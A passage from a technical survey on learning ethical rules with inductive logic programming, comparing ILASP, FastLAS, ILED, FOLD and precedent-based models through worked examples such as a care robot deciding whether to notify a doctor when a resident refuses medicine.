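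### Why the shortest hypothesis wins

Many hypotheses usually fit the examples, and ILASP returns the one with the fewest literals, counting both heads and bodies. *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2020) justifies this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest solution.

Memorising the verdicts takes one literal per unethical case, while a rule with two conditions takes three literals however many cases it covers. So if there are more than three such cases, the rule is shorter than the list. Law and colleagues show the effect with three coins. If ILASP is given one round of tosses, the shortest program lists how each coin landed. If it is also given a second round with a different outcome, that list no longer fits, and ILASP learns that every coin lands on either heads or tails.

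Under this preference, the learner leaves out every ethical exception that the cases don't force it to include, because each exception adds at least one literal. It will therefore learn sweeping rules from a file that contains only clear wrongdoing and clearly innocent behaviour. The most useful cases are acceptable acts that closely resemble wrong ones. As D'Asaro observes, an example is informative only if some candidate rule gets it wrong. By that standard, `eee` is uninformative in the slogan experiment because any rule that gets `zzz` right also gets `eee` right.

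Length doesn't always determine which rule is chosen either. In a small access-control task from D'Asaro, a manager with high clearance gets permission and a junior employee with low clearance does not. "Managers may" and "people with high clearance may" both fit these cases and are equally short. FastLAS, a faster system related to ILASP, returns the rule about managers. If D'Asaro adds one line that gives conditions about roles a higher penalty, FastLAS returns the rule about clearance from the same cases. In larger tasks, D'Asaro found that the choice among equally good rules could change from one run to the next. A care home that retrained its robot on the same verdicts could therefore find it following a different rule.

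*Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) proposes another measure of simplicity. The system that uses it does better than a leading length-based system when examples are few or unbalanced, and it can learn from positive examples alone. Both properties would be useful in ethics. However, ILASP is guaranteed to find the best program by its own measure if it has enough time and memory, and this system has no such guarantee.

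### Making the search faster

The versions of ILASP accept the same kinds of task but search differently. ILASP1 rules out wrong hypotheses one at a time. ILASP2 identifies why a hypothesis violates a negative example and excludes every other hypothesis that fails for the same reason. ILASP2i adds a way to handle many examples. It starts with the empty hypothesis, finds an example that this gets wrong, and learns a hypothesis for that example alone. It then looks for another example that the new hypothesis gets wrong, and continues until there are none left. A few such examples often represent all the rest, and Law and colleagues report that ILASP2i can be more than 100 times faster than ILASP2 on tasks with hundreds of examples.

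This shortcut works less well when some examples may be wrong, because a single mismatch no longer rules out a hypothesis. ILASP3 therefore translates each troublesome example into conditions on the hypothesis, such as "contains at least one of these rules and none of those", and checks which other examples depend on the same conditions. These conditions can become very long. ILASP4 uses shorter ones. A correct hypothesis has to meet them, but meeting them doesn't guarantee that a hypothesis is correct, so ILASP4 may have to return to the same example several times.

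Law timed these versions on two kinds of problem. The first is learning what makes a graph Hamiltonian, meaning that some cycle visits every node exactly once. The second is learning which moves an agent may make on a grid. The times are in seconds, and the last column is for the faster of two variants of ILASP4.

| Task | ILASP2i | ILASP3 | ILASP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian graphs, 200 examples | 3.09 | 64.12 | 2.59 |
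| Hamiltonian graphs, 180 examples, 5% mislabelled | over 1,800 | 62.98 | 43.59 |
| Permitted moves, 200 examples | 29.39 | 57.34 | 32.86 |
| Permitted moves with a concept to invent, 50 examples | 2.56 | 1,091.98 | 11.97 |

The newest version of ILASP is not always the fastest. ILASP's website recommends the older algorithms, which are all available in the current release, for simpler tasks, such as those without mislabelled examples. The published ethics tasks are simple in this way, and with five or six cases, the choice of version hardly matters.

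All versions of ILASP first write out the whole rule space, which becomes impossible when the vocabulary is large. FastLAS, from the same research group, uses the examples to construct a much smaller set of candidate rules that is certain to contain a best solution. D'Asaro illustrates the difference with a vocabulary of one head and two conditions, for which ILASP lists ten possible rules and FastLAS, given a single example, keeps one.

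FastLAS gains its speed by learning a narrower range of programs. It cannot learn recursive rules, choices between alternatives or preferences, and it can learn a constraint only in the form of a rule for a special head such as `violated`. Programmers can work around some of these limits. For example, a rule might need to cover harm that an action causes through a chain of events. FastLAS could not learn the definition of a causal chain, because it is recursive, but a programmer could write it into the background knowledge and let FastLAS use the result as a condition in the rule.

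FastLAS also has two algorithms. The original one requires that the examples mention the very predicate it has to learn. The second drops this requirement, which is useful when people report faults but never state what is allowed. In one of D'Asaro's tasks, the background knowledge contains this rule:

```
fault :- did(A), not permitted(A), act(A).
```

The examples record only whether there was a fault. The original algorithm finds no solution. The second algorithm reasons backwards from the faults and learns that an act is permitted if it is authorised.

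FastLAS can also find numerical limits on its own, but only at values that occur in the cases. When D'Asaro gave it cases of adults aged 20 and 40 and minors aged 10 and 17, it set the limit at 20. If a machine learned an age of consent this way, the limit would depend on the ages of the people in the cases.

A loose language bias slows FastLAS down too. D'Asaro ran one small task with different limits on the number of variables in a rule. The task took 0.06 seconds with a limit of two variables, 0.09 seconds with three and 1.7 seconds with four. D'Asaro stopped the run with five after two minutes. All the runs that finished learned the same rule.

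The example in D'Asaro's tutorial that comes closest to a realistic rulebook uses an access log with 409 granted requests and 40 refused ones. FastLAS took about 20 seconds to produce around 55 rules for granting requests, some of which apply to a single user or department. On unseen requests, the rules scored an F1 of 0.929, almost the same as the developers' published 0.928. If the unseen requests have a similar mix, granting every request would score higher, at about 0.95. When D'Asaro let FastLAS ignore outliers for a penalty, it returned about nine readable rules and scored 0.974.

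Recent comparisons of learning algorithms provide little evidence about how well they would learn ethical rules. *Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models* (2025) tested a new algorithm, ILSMmin, against ILASP4 on 100 small medical tasks. Both solved every task, but ILSMmin was much faster. However, the tasks used complete answer sets and rules without variables, whereas ILASP is designed for partial descriptions and general rules. A learner of ethical rules must handle both, because case records are incomplete and the rules have to apply to people who aren't in them.

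The main differences between the three systems are these:

| | XHAIL | ILASP4 | FastLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns defaults with `not` | yes | yes | yes |
| Learns constraints | no | yes | only through a special head |
| Finds a best hypothesis | not always | yes | yes |
| Measure of "best" | mainly length | length | chosen by the user |
| Lists the whole rule space first | no | yes | no |

### What happens when another case arrives

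Older ILP systems took positive examples one at a time, adding rules for each without revisiting earlier ones. This works as long as new rules can only add conclusions. If rules contain `not`, however, a rule added for one case can reverse the verdict on an earlier one, so learners of ASP programs have to consider all the cases together.

For each new case, XHAIL has to relearn its rules from the old and new cases together. Dyoub and colleagues list this among its drawbacks, and they planned to move to ILED, which revises its existing rules instead. ILASP also takes the full set of cases as input. Even within a single run, it checks every example in each round and searches for a new hypothesis from scratch.

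FastLAS can save its analysis of earlier cases in a file and load that file when new cases arrive, so the user submits only the new ones. The result is as good as if it had learned from all the cases at once. In D'Asaro's demonstration, p holds in a first case where a and b are both true, and does not hold in a second where neither is. FastLAS learns `p :- a`. In a third case, added later, a is true but p does not hold. FastLAS then drops the old rule instead of adding a condition to it, and returns `p :- b`, which is just as short and fits all three cases. If p meant "unethical", a person who had approved the first rule would now have to assess a completely different one.

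## Adding an exception when a new verdict contradicts the rule

FastLAS replaced its old rule with an unrelated one, which is a drastic response to a single contradicting verdict. People more often keep the rule and narrow it. A learner can do this by adding a condition to the rule, or by leaving the rule unchanged and writing a separate exception clause. The two methods can produce the same verdicts, but one result may be much easier to read and change than the other.

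### Five windows of advertising claims

In *Logic-based Machine Learning for Transparent Ethical Agents* (2020), Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues give a complete example of a learned ethical rule changing as verdicts arrive. They used ILED, which Nikos Katzouris, Alexander Artikis and Georgios Paliouras published in 2015 for data that arrive in batches called windows. In their example, each window contains one answer from a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot has to learn that a claim about a product, such as "a healthy way to lose weight", needs a verified scientific certificate.

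| Window | Makes a claim? | Verified certificate? | Verdict | Conditions in the rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | unethical | none |
| 2 | yes | no | unethical | none |
| 3 | no | yes | not unethical | `notverifiedcertificate` |
| 4 | yes | yes | not unethical | `notverifiedcertificate` |
| 5 | no | no | not unethical | `notverifiedcertificate`, `claim` |

From the first case, ILED builds the kernel rule, as XHAIL would. It includes both facts about the answer, the claim and the missing certificate. ILED then keeps only the conditions that the verdicts require. One unethical answer requires none, so the first rule is

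```
unethical(V) :- answer(V).
```

Under the rule learned so far, every answer is unethical. The second case is consistent with this rule, and a chatbot deployed at that point would have classified "good morning" as a violation.

Window 3 contains the first acceptable answer, which contradicts the rule. For each rule, ILED stores a support set, made up of the kernel rules for the cases that the rule must continue to cover. It searches these for a condition that excludes the new answer without losing the old ones. Either condition would work, because the new answer makes no claim and has a certificate. ILED adds `notverifiedcertificate`. Window 4 changes nothing. The answer in window 5 has no certificate but makes no claim either, so ILED adds `claim`:

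```
unethical(X1) :- answer(X1), notverifiedcertificate(X1), claim(X1).
```

If ILED had chosen `claim` in window 3, it would have had to add the other condition in window 4, and the final rule would have been the same.

Both contradictions therefore added a condition to a single rule, and ILED never wrote an exception clause. The mode declarations ruled one out, because they allowed only `unethical` in the head of a rule and left no other predicate in which to define an exception. The negation as failure that makes the rule a default is in the background knowledge, which people wrote:

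```
notverifiedcertificate(X) :- not verifiedcertificate(X), claim(X).
```

Dyoub and colleagues also wrote the target rule by hand earlier in the paper. In that version, an answer is unethical if it makes a claim and is not known to have a verified certificate.

The last revision seems to be an artifact of how the case was recorded. The background rule derives `notverifiedcertificate` only for answers that make a claim. The answer in window 5 makes no claim, but the case lists `notverifiedcertificate` as a fact. Without that fact, the rule from window 3 would have given the right verdict, and ILED would not have needed to add `claim`.

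The five cases also cover all four combinations of the two properties, so the run shows how ILED revises a rule but leaves no new combination for testing the revised rule. ILED cannot narrow the rule further because the rule already contains every condition in the kernel rule. If someone approved an uncertified claim that soap removes dirt, ILED would need a new property in its vocabulary, such as `common_knowledge`.

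Dyoub and colleagues mention ILASP in this paper only as an "immediate future direction", and it is unclear whether they later used it. The 2022 care-home experiments used XHAIL. *Learning Domain Ethical Principles from Interactions with Users* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2022) again combines ASP with ILP in a dialogue system, but its abstract does not name the learner. The group's most recent work, *Towards practical ethics for AI* (Dyoub, Lisi and colleagues, 2026), is a review that proposes a framework for deriving ethical rules from experience and illustrates it with medical case studies.

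### A resident refuses a medicine

An invented example shows what ILASP would do with a series of contradicting verdicts. A resident refuses a medicine, and a care robot has to decide whether to notify the doctor. Someone has judged five cases:

1. Going without the medicine would cause serious harm. Notify the doctor.
2. It would not cause serious harm. Do not notify.
3. It would cause serious harm, but the resident refused this treatment in advance, in writing. Do not notify.
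4. As in case 3, but the resident signed the refusal under pressure. Notify.
5. As in case 4, but without serious harm. Do not notify.

For ILASP, each case becomes an example with its own context:

```
#pos(c1, {notify}, {}, {serious_harm.}).
#pos(c2, {}, {notify}, {}).
#pos(c3, {}, {notify}, {serious_harm. advance_refusal.}).
#pos(c4, {notify}, {}, {serious_harm. advance_refusal. pressured.}).
#pos(c5, {}, {notify}, {advance_refusal. pressured.}).
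```

#modeh(notify).
#modeb(serious_harm).
#modeb(advance_refusal).
#modeb(pressured).
```

The body conditions may appear with or without `not`. With only three properties, it is possible to find the shortest hypothesis at each stage by hand:

| After case | Shortest hypothesis | Literals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `notify.` | 1 |
| 2 | `notify :- serious_harm.` | 2 |
| 3 | `notify :- serious_harm, not advance_refusal.` | 3 |
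| 4 | `notify :- serious_harm, not advance_refusal.` `notify :- pressured.` | 5 |
| 5 | `notify :- serious_harm, not advance_refusal.` `notify :- serious_harm, pressured.` | 6 |

Up to case 3, the example develops much like the chatbot's rule. The current rule applies where it shouldn't, and adding a condition corrects it. In case 4, however, the rule doesn't apply even though the robot should call the doctor. Adding conditions can only make the rule apply less often, so the learner needs a second rule.

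The new rule has to cover case 4 but not case 3, and the only recorded difference between them is the pressure. The shortest rule that works is `notify :- pressured`, but it is too broad. The judge thought that a refusal signed under pressure should not count, whereas this rule makes the robot call the doctor whenever there was pressure, even if the resident has only skipped a vitamin pill. Case 5 is needed to correct this.

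### The same verdicts with a visible exception

There is another hypothesis with six literals that fits all five cases:

```
notify :- serious_harm, not ab.
ab :- advance_refusal, not pressured.
```

The name `ab`, short for "abnormal", is traditional for a predicate that a learner invents to hold exceptions. The first line is the default rule. The second is an exception clause, and its `not pressured` is an exception to the exception.

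This nested version gives the same verdicts as the two flat rules in all eight combinations of the three properties. Under both, the robot notifies the doctor if there is serious harm and either pressure or no refusal. The examples therefore can't determine which version ILASP returns. If the mode declarations leave out `ab`, only the flat version is available. If they allow `ab` in heads and bodies, the two versions tie, and ILASP may return either.

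A programmer who wants the nested version can insist on it. Suppose that the rules for `notify` may mention only `serious_harm` and `not ab`, while the rules for `ab` may mention only the refusal and the pressure, with or without `not`. After case 3, the shortest hypothesis is longer than before, with five literals:

```
notify :- serious_harm, not ab.
ab :- advance_refusal.
```

Case 4 adds `not pressured` to the exception clause, and case 5 changes nothing. With this restriction, the learner never proposes calling the doctor about a vitamin pill, and it reaches the right answer one case earlier. But this is because the programmer decided in advance that pressure matters only as a reason to disregard a refusal. A judge might think that pressure on a resident is worth reporting even when there is no danger to health. No permitted hypothesis could fit both that verdict and the first three.

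Language bias can also determine whether an exception applies to a kind of case or just to one individual. In Law and colleagues' example with three coins, a negative example rules out tails for the coin c1. ILASP keeps its general rules about heads and tails and adds the fact `heads(c1).` The constraint `:- tails(c1).` would have the same effect, but the mode declarations don't allow a coin's name in the body of a rule. An exception by name is reasonable for a biased coin, but in a care home, "notify the doctor, except about Dave" would fit a verdict about Dave without giving a reason for it.

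### Explaining and revising the two versions

A predicate for the exception can help when a system has to explain its verdicts. Dyoub and colleagues' chatbot system takes its justifications from the answer set. In their example, it classes an answer as unethical because the answer makes a claim for which there is "no verified certificate". They add a rule that derives `-verifiedcertificate` when no certificate is on record, so that the explanation can include the missing certificate.

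The care robot has the same problem in case 3. Under the flat version, the answer set contains only the two facts of the case, serious harm and an advance refusal. Neither rule for `notify` applies, and nothing marks the refusal as the reason. The nested version adds `ab`. If a person renames it `valid_refusal`, the robot can report that it did not call the doctor because of a valid refusal.

In case 4, the flat version gives a misleading explanation. It derives `notify` from serious harm and pressure, as if the pressure were a reason to call. In the nested version, the harm is the reason, and the pressure only stops the exception from applying. To explain this, the system still has to find out which condition of the exception clause failed, because `ab` is missing from the answer set.

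The nested version is also easier to extend. If, in a sixth case, the resident has withdrawn the refusal and the judge says to notify the doctor, adding `not withdrawn` to the exception clause brings the nested version to seven literals. The flat version needs a third rule, which brings it to eight literals, or nine once a case without serious harm shows that the rule has to mention harm. With k reasons to disregard a refusal, the nested version needs 5 + k literals and the flat version needs 3 + 3k. The two are the same length for one reason, but the nested version is shorter for two or more, so ILASP's preference for short hypotheses then favours it, as long as `ab` is in the vocabulary.

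The two versions can also stop agreeing after a revision. Go back to the five original cases and add one in which there is serious harm but the doctor already knows, so the robot should not notify. The shortest change to the flat version leaves one rule as it was:

```
notify :- serious_harm, not advance_refusal, not doctor_informed.
notify :- serious_harm, pressured.
```

The robot will still call an informed doctor if there was pressure. In the nested version, `not doctor_informed` goes into the only rule for `notify` and applies to everyone. Both revised programs have seven literals and fit all the cases. A programmer who requires exceptions to stay out of the main rule can instead add a second exception clause, `ab :- doctor_informed.`, to the nested version without changing the existing lines.

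Dyoub and colleagues recommend that ethicists either write the rules or approve learned ones by consensus. Adding an exception would suit this kind of oversight, since the ethicists could concentrate on the new clause and its effect on the verdicts. They should also check how each default in the exception treats missing information. Under `not pressured`, a refusal counts as valid until someone records pressure. If the ethicists would rather have the robot call the doctor when nobody has checked, the clause should instead require a fact such as `confirmed_voluntary`.

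### Learning exceptions by swapping the examples

ILP researchers worked on exceptions long before anyone applied ILP to ethics. In *Non-Monotonic Learning* (1991), Michael Bain and Stephen Muggleton proposed repairing a rule that covers too much by adding a new predicate, negated with `not`, to its body. The new predicate describes the cases that the rule got wrong, and the learner can then look for a rule about those cases too.

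Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta (2017), in *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories*, built a learner, FOLD, around this idea. They credit a later paper by Ashwin Srinivasan, Muggleton and Bain with first discussing its central step, swapping the positive and negative examples. They also describe an alternative algorithm that Yannis Dimopoulos and Antonis Kakas published in 1995. It too looks for patterns in the negative examples, but it writes exceptions as rules with classical negation instead of negation as failure, and it uses the order of the rules to decide which one applies.

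FOLD extends FOIL, an older system by Ross Quinlan. FOIL can add negated conditions to a rule, but it treats them like any others. Given two birds that fly, a penguin and a cat, FOIL learns

```
fly(X) :- not cat(X), not penguin(X).
```

This fits the examples, but it also implies that stones fly. An algorithm by Chiaki Sakama had a related problem. In an example from Shakerin and colleagues, its rule is that birds fly unless they are cats, penguins, bears or crippled, but the conditions about cats and bears are useless.

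FOLD avoids such rules by leaving `not` until the end:

1. Start with a rule that has no conditions, so that it covers everything.
2. Add the positive condition with the highest information gain, and repeat while the gain is above zero.
3. If the rule still covers negative examples, swap the positive and negative examples and start again at step 1. The resulting rule describes the exceptions.
4. Store that rule under a new name, such as `ab0`, and add `not ab0` to the original rule.

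Information gain measures how much a condition raises the proportion of positive examples among those that the rule covers:

gain = t × (log₂ (p₁ / (p₁ + n₁)) − log₂ (p₀ / (p₀ + n₀)))

Here p₀ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples covered before adding the condition, p₁ and n₁ are the numbers covered afterwards, and t is the number of positive examples covered both before and after. For the birds, FOLD first adds `bird(X)`, which removes the cat. The penguin is left over, so FOLD swaps the examples and learns a rule for it:

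```
fly(X) :- bird(X), not ab0(X).
ab0(X) :- penguin(X).
```

The medicine cases require a second swap. Cases 1 and 4 are positive, and the other three are negative. At the start, `serious_harm` has a gain of 1.47, `pressured` has 0.32 and `advance_refusal` has −0.26. FOLD adds `serious_harm`, and the rule now covers both positive cases but also case 3. After the first swap, FOLD looks for a rule that covers case 3 but not cases 1 and 4. It adds `advance_refusal`, with a gain of 0.58, but this also covers case 4. It therefore swaps again, now to separate case 4 from case 3, and finds `pressured`:

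```
notify :- serious_harm, not ab0.
ab0 :- advance_refusal, not ab1.
ab1 :- pressured.
```

Each swap has added a level of exceptions. The program has eight literals, two more than ILASP's shortest program, but nobody had to declare the invented predicates.

However, this outcome depends on a judgement that the paper leaves vague. Before the first swap, `pressured` still has a gain of 0.58, because adding it to the rule would remove case 3. It would also remove case 1, which is half of the positive cases. Shakerin and colleagues require that a new condition not reduce the number of positive examples "significantly", without giving a number. If losing half is acceptable, FOLD adds the condition and then writes another rule for case 1:

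```
notify :- serious_harm, pressured.
notify :- serious_harm, not ab0.
ab0 :- advance_refusal.
```

The verdicts are the same, but the exception to the exception has become a separate rule.

This happened in FOLD's own example of nested exceptions, in which birds fly, penguins don't, and imaginary "super penguins" do. FOLD learns that birds fly unless they are penguins, and adds a separate rule that super penguins fly. The separate rule does no harm here because the background knowledge makes every super penguin a penguin and every penguin a bird. In ethics, the fact that cancels an exception can often occur without the exception, as when a resident is under pressure but in no danger. A separate rule can then give the wrong verdict, as `notify :- pressured` did.

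### What FOLD learned from larger datasets

FOLD learned nested exceptions from a standard dataset of 7,724 mushrooms. One of its rules classifies mushrooms with narrow gills as poisonous, with two exceptions. The first covers mushrooms with crowded gills, but it does not apply if the stalk is of the "enlarging" type. The second covers odourless mushrooms, unless they grow in clusters or have a scaly stalk below the ring.

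Shakerin and colleagues compare the four rules FOLD learns for `poisonous` with the nine that other ILP systems produce, which have two conditions each. Their count leaves out five exception clauses, which bring FOLD's total to nine as well. FOLD's program is still shorter, with 21 literals to 27, but it is harder to read than four rules would be, because a reader has to follow `ab2` to `ab1` and `ab0` to find the exceptions.

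Another dataset, on labour contracts, contains something closer to verdicts, because it classes each contract as good or bad. FOLD-R, a version that also handles numbers, learned three rules for good contracts. Here are two of them, with their exception clauses:

```
good_cont(X) :- wage_inc_f(X,A), A > 2, not ab0(X).
good_cont(X) :- holidays(X,A), A > 11.
ab0(X) :- no_long_disability_help(X).
ab0(X) :- no_pension(X).
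```

A wage increase of more than 2% makes a contract good unless the contract lacks a pension or help with long-term disability. These exceptions block only the wage rule, so a contract with 12 days of holiday and no pension is still good under the holiday rule. An ethical exception meant to be absolute would have to appear in every rule that could produce the verdict.

Shakerin and colleagues tested FOLD-R on ten standard datasets against Aleph, a widely used ILP system in which the user has to introduce exception predicates by hand. FOLD-R was more accurate on six, equally accurate on three and slightly less so on one. Several of the differences were only one percentage point, too small to mean much. The largest was on a set of 125 credit records, where FOLD-R scored 81% and Aleph 53%. FOLD-R's program for this dataset contained four rules with exceptions. On the two datasets where Shakerin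 and colleagues report that FOLD-R found no exceptions, the systems were within a point of each other. This suggests that exceptions account for at least part of the improvement, though none of the datasets was about ethics.

Shakerin and colleagues also prove that FOLD always finishes and fits every training example. This is less impressive than it sounds, because FOLD can list examples by name when it finds no pattern. When they add a jet to the birds with no information except that it flies, FOLD learns

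```
fly(X) :- member(X, [jet]).
```

FOLD treats the jet as noise, but the problem is that nobody recorded that jets have engines. FOLD could not distinguish a mistaken ethical verdict from a correct one whose reason was missing from the facts. *Heuristic Based Induction of Answer Set Programs* (2018), which extends FOLD towards combinatorial problems, also separates exceptions from noise by whether they show a pattern.

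A more basic weakness is that FOLD picks one condition at a time instead of looking for the best program as a whole. Shakerin (2019) notes in *Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models* that this can produce poor rules, and that FOIL's greedy search, on which FOLD is based, also loses accuracy when there are too few examples. One remedy, LIME-FOLD, first trains a statistical model and estimates which features mattered most to each of its decisions. FOLD then learns from those features only. On census data about who earns more than $50,000, LIME-FOLD produced six rules, which were more accurate than the nearly 130 produced by Aleph. LIME-FOLD would help little with the published ethics tasks, because five or six cases are too few to train a useful statistical model.

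Later versions still swap the positive and negative examples, and *FOLD-R++* (2021), designed for larger datasets, shows this more clearly. When it looks for a rule about the penguin, the birds that fly become the negative examples. In the 2017 walkthrough, the set of negative examples is empty at this step, so nothing would prevent the exception from covering every bird.

*A Clustering and Demotion Based Algorithm for Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (2021) describes a clean-up step that runs after FOLD. The step removes a condition if the rule covers few additional negative examples without it. It then tries removing whole clauses, starting with those that cover the fewest positive examples. This is a sensible way to shorten a program learned from thousands of mushroom examples. In the medicine program, though, every exception is based on a single case, so `not ab1`, which protects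 residents who signed under pressure, could be one of the first conditions removed.

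## Settling a contradiction by ranking rules

Exception clauses resolve a contradiction by changing when a rule applies. A programmer can also leave two conflicting rules as they are and record which one takes precedence. For the resident who refuses a medicine, case 3, with serious harm and a written refusal, leads to this:

```
harm rule:      serious_harm    ⇒ notify
refusal rule:   advance_refusal ⇒ -notify
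refusal rule > harm rule
```

The arrow ⇒ marks a rule that a higher-ranking rule can override, and `-notify` means the robot should not notify the doctor. In case 1, only the harm rule applies, so the robot notifies the doctor. In case 3, both rules apply, and the refusal rule overrides the harm rule. In case 2, neither applies, so `-notify` has to come from a fallback rule that has no conditions and ranks lowest.

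Ranking the rules is closer to Ross's view that an outweighed duty persists, since the harm rule still applies in case 3 but a higher-ranked rule overrides it. Ross would have rejected a fixed order of duties, though.

### What a ranking cannot express

In case 4 the resident signed the refusal under pressure, and the correct verdict is to notify. Reversing the order of the two rules gives this verdict but makes case 3 wrong. Adding `pressured ⇒ notify` at the top of the ranking also fixes case 4, but the robot then wrongly calls the doctor in case 5, where there is pressure but no serious harm.

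No order fits all five cases if each rule above the fallback depends on a single fact. The rule that decides case 4, meaning the highest-ranking one that applies, must give the verdict "notify". If that rule depends on harm, it also decides case 3. If it depends on the refusal or the pressure, it also decides case 5. The correct verdict in both of those cases is not to notify.

A rule with two conditions, `serious_harm, pressured ⇒ notify`, does fit if it is ranked highest. But it repeats the harm rule, and each further reason to call the doctor would need a similar copy. Like the flat program in the previous section, it also makes pressure a reason to call instead of a reason to disregard the refusal.

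Philosophers distinguish between a reason being outweighed and being undercut. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) uses the term "undercutter" for a consideration that reduces the weight of a reason to nothing but does not itself count for or against any action. A ranking can express that one reason outweighs another, but undercutting requires a statement about a rule, in this case that the refusal rule does not apply under pressure.

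ASP has no built-in ranking of ordinary rules, but a programmer can translate one into `not` conditions:

```
notify  :- serious_harm, not refusal_applies.
-notify :- refusal_applies.
refusal_applies :- advance_refusal, not pressured.
```

The condition `not refusal_applies` implements the ranking, and `not pressured` is the undercutter. Apart from the line for `-notify`, this is the nested program from the previous section with `ab` renamed. The same translation works for longer rankings. Wherever two rules have opposite conclusions, the lower-ranked rule gets a condition that the higher-ranked one does not apply. Five rules for notifying and five against require 25 of these conditions, while the ranking itself is a list of ten rules.

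### Horty's default theories

The philosopher John Horty worked out the logic of ranked defaults in detail. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, use his version with fixed priorities. A theory ⟨W, D, <⟩ consists of known facts W, default rules D and an order <, where δ < δ′ means that δ′ has the higher priority. As with answer sets, the method is to guess and check. The guess is a set S of rules to follow, called a scenario. Given S, a rule is

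- triggered if W and the conclusions of S entail its premise,
- conflicted if W and the conclusions of S entail the opposite of its conclusion,
- defeated if a triggered rule of higher priority has a conclusion that, together with W, contradicts its own.

The binding rules are those that are triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. If they are exactly the rules in S, then S is a proper scenario, and its conclusions are what the agent ought to do. In case 3, the facts trigger both the harm rule H and the refusal rule R, whatever the guess:

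| Guess S | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no rules | none | H | R | no |
| H | R | H | none | no |
| R | H | H | R | yes |
| H and R | both | H | none | no |

Without the order, no rule would be defeated, and both {H} and {R} would be proper. Baum and colleagues have their agent choose at random in such cases.

They designed the theory as a filter on the actions of a reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards. The agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge in a small grid world. One rule is to wait if somebody is on the bridge, because crossing would push them off. Another is to rescue anyone who is drowning, and this one has priority. If the agent can reach the drowning person without crossing the bridge, both rules bind, because W then contains no statement that waiting and rescuing exclude each other. An exception clause would be cruder,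 because under "wait unless somebody is drowning" the duty to wait lapses even when the agent could fulfil both duties.

The agent learns its rules and their order from a "moral judge". When the agent violates an obligation, the judge tells it what it should have done and which fact was the reason for it. The agent adds the corresponding rule if it doesn't have it yet, and updates the order. In an example from *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), the rule the agent has learned to rank last is the one against pushing people off the bridge. Because the order comes entirely from the judge, a judge with the opposite view could have taught it to rank rescuing last instead.

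Baum and colleagues allow only one fact in the premise of a rule, so their agent could not learn the medicine cases. If the judge says "notify, because of the harm" in case 4, the agent will rank the harm rule above the refusal rule and get case 3 wrong. Correcting case 3 will reverse the ranking and make case 4 wrong again, and so on indefinitely. To prevent this, someone would have to add a combined label such as "refusal under pressure". Baum and colleagues left evaluating their design for later work.

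### Rankings that come from precedent

Courts in common-law countries have long developed rules through individual decisions. In 2022, Ilaria Canavotto and Horty proposed building up a machine's norms in the same way. Nobody has to write a complete theory first, and different people can decide different cases. Canavotto's talk *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (2023) describes the approach as piecemeal, distributed and responsive to particular circumstances, and discusses a robot childminder as a possible application.

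The formal model is Horty's "reason model" of precedent, which Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, sets out. Every relevant fact, or factor, favours one of two sides. A decided case consists of a set of factors X, an outcome, and a rule that gives the reason for the outcome. The decision implies that this reason outranks every reason for the losing side that was present. Formally, for a reason U on the losing side and a reason V on the winning side,

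U < V if U ⊆ X and V contains the reason given in the rule.

A new decision is permitted if it does not imply U < V where an earlier one implies V < U. Applied to the medicine cases in which there was a refusal, the model gives this:

| Case | For notifying | Against | Reason given | Implied priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | harm | refusal | refusal | {harm} < {refusal} |
| 4 | harm, pressure | refusal | harm and pressure | {refusal} < {harm, pressure} |
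| 5 | pressure | refusal | refusal | {pressure} < {refusal} |

These priorities are consistent because they rank sets of factors rather than single ones. But the judge in case 4 could not have given harm alone as the reason, because that would imply {refusal} < {harm}, which contradicts case 3. To depart from a precedent, a judge has to identify a difference between the cases.

Unlike a learned program, precedents leave some questions open. Suppose there is serious harm, the resident has refused, and the doctor already knows, which counts against notifying. Case 3 settles this, because the argument against notifying is now even stronger. If the resident has not refused but the other facts are the same, none of the cases constrains the decision. The robot can then ask a person, whose answer becomes a precedent. ILASP's six-literal program would notify the doctor without indicating that the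 situation was new. The precedent model seems better here for an ethical adviser, although a robot alone with a resident at night still has to decide what to do.

The model requires someone to decide in advance which side each factor favours. Pressure has to count in favour of notifying, so the model treats an undercutter as an ordinary reason. *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (Canavotto and Horty, 2023) offers a way to avoid this by letting earlier decisions about intermediate factors constrain later decisions too. "Valid refusal" could be such a factor. Pressure would then bear on whether the refusal is valid, and its validity would bear on whether to notify.

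With several judges, some precedents will clash. If a second judge decides a case just like case 3 in favour of notifying, because of the harm, no later decision can make the collection consistent again, so the original requirement cannot be met. Canavotto studies a weaker requirement that Horty suggested, under which a new decision must add no new inconsistencies. She proves that at least one decision is then always permitted, and that the precedents never require two opposite decisions. In the example, if the next case has the same two factors, the robot may decide it either way.

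She also shows that the check is practical. With ten factors on each side, there are more than a million (2²⁰) pairs of opposing reasons. Her shortcut compares reasons from the decided cases instead, and with 50 cases on each side it needs at most 150 comparisons.

Others are developing the idea further. *Towards a generalized Reason model* (Thoelke 2024), a thesis from Vienna, treats the reason model as a way to combine hand-written norms with learning. A project led by Horty, Agata Ciabattoni and Cristinel Mateis, and funded by the Vienna science fund WWTF, aims to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form AI systems can use, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions.

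### Learning an order from comparisons

ILASP can learn a ranking of outcomes through weak constraints, which begin with `:~` and attach a cost to an answer set instead of eliminating it. For the medicine example, one could write:

```
notify :- not wait.
wait :- not notify.
:~ notify, advance_refusal. [1@3]
:~ wait, serious_harm. [1@2]
:~ notify. [1@1]
```

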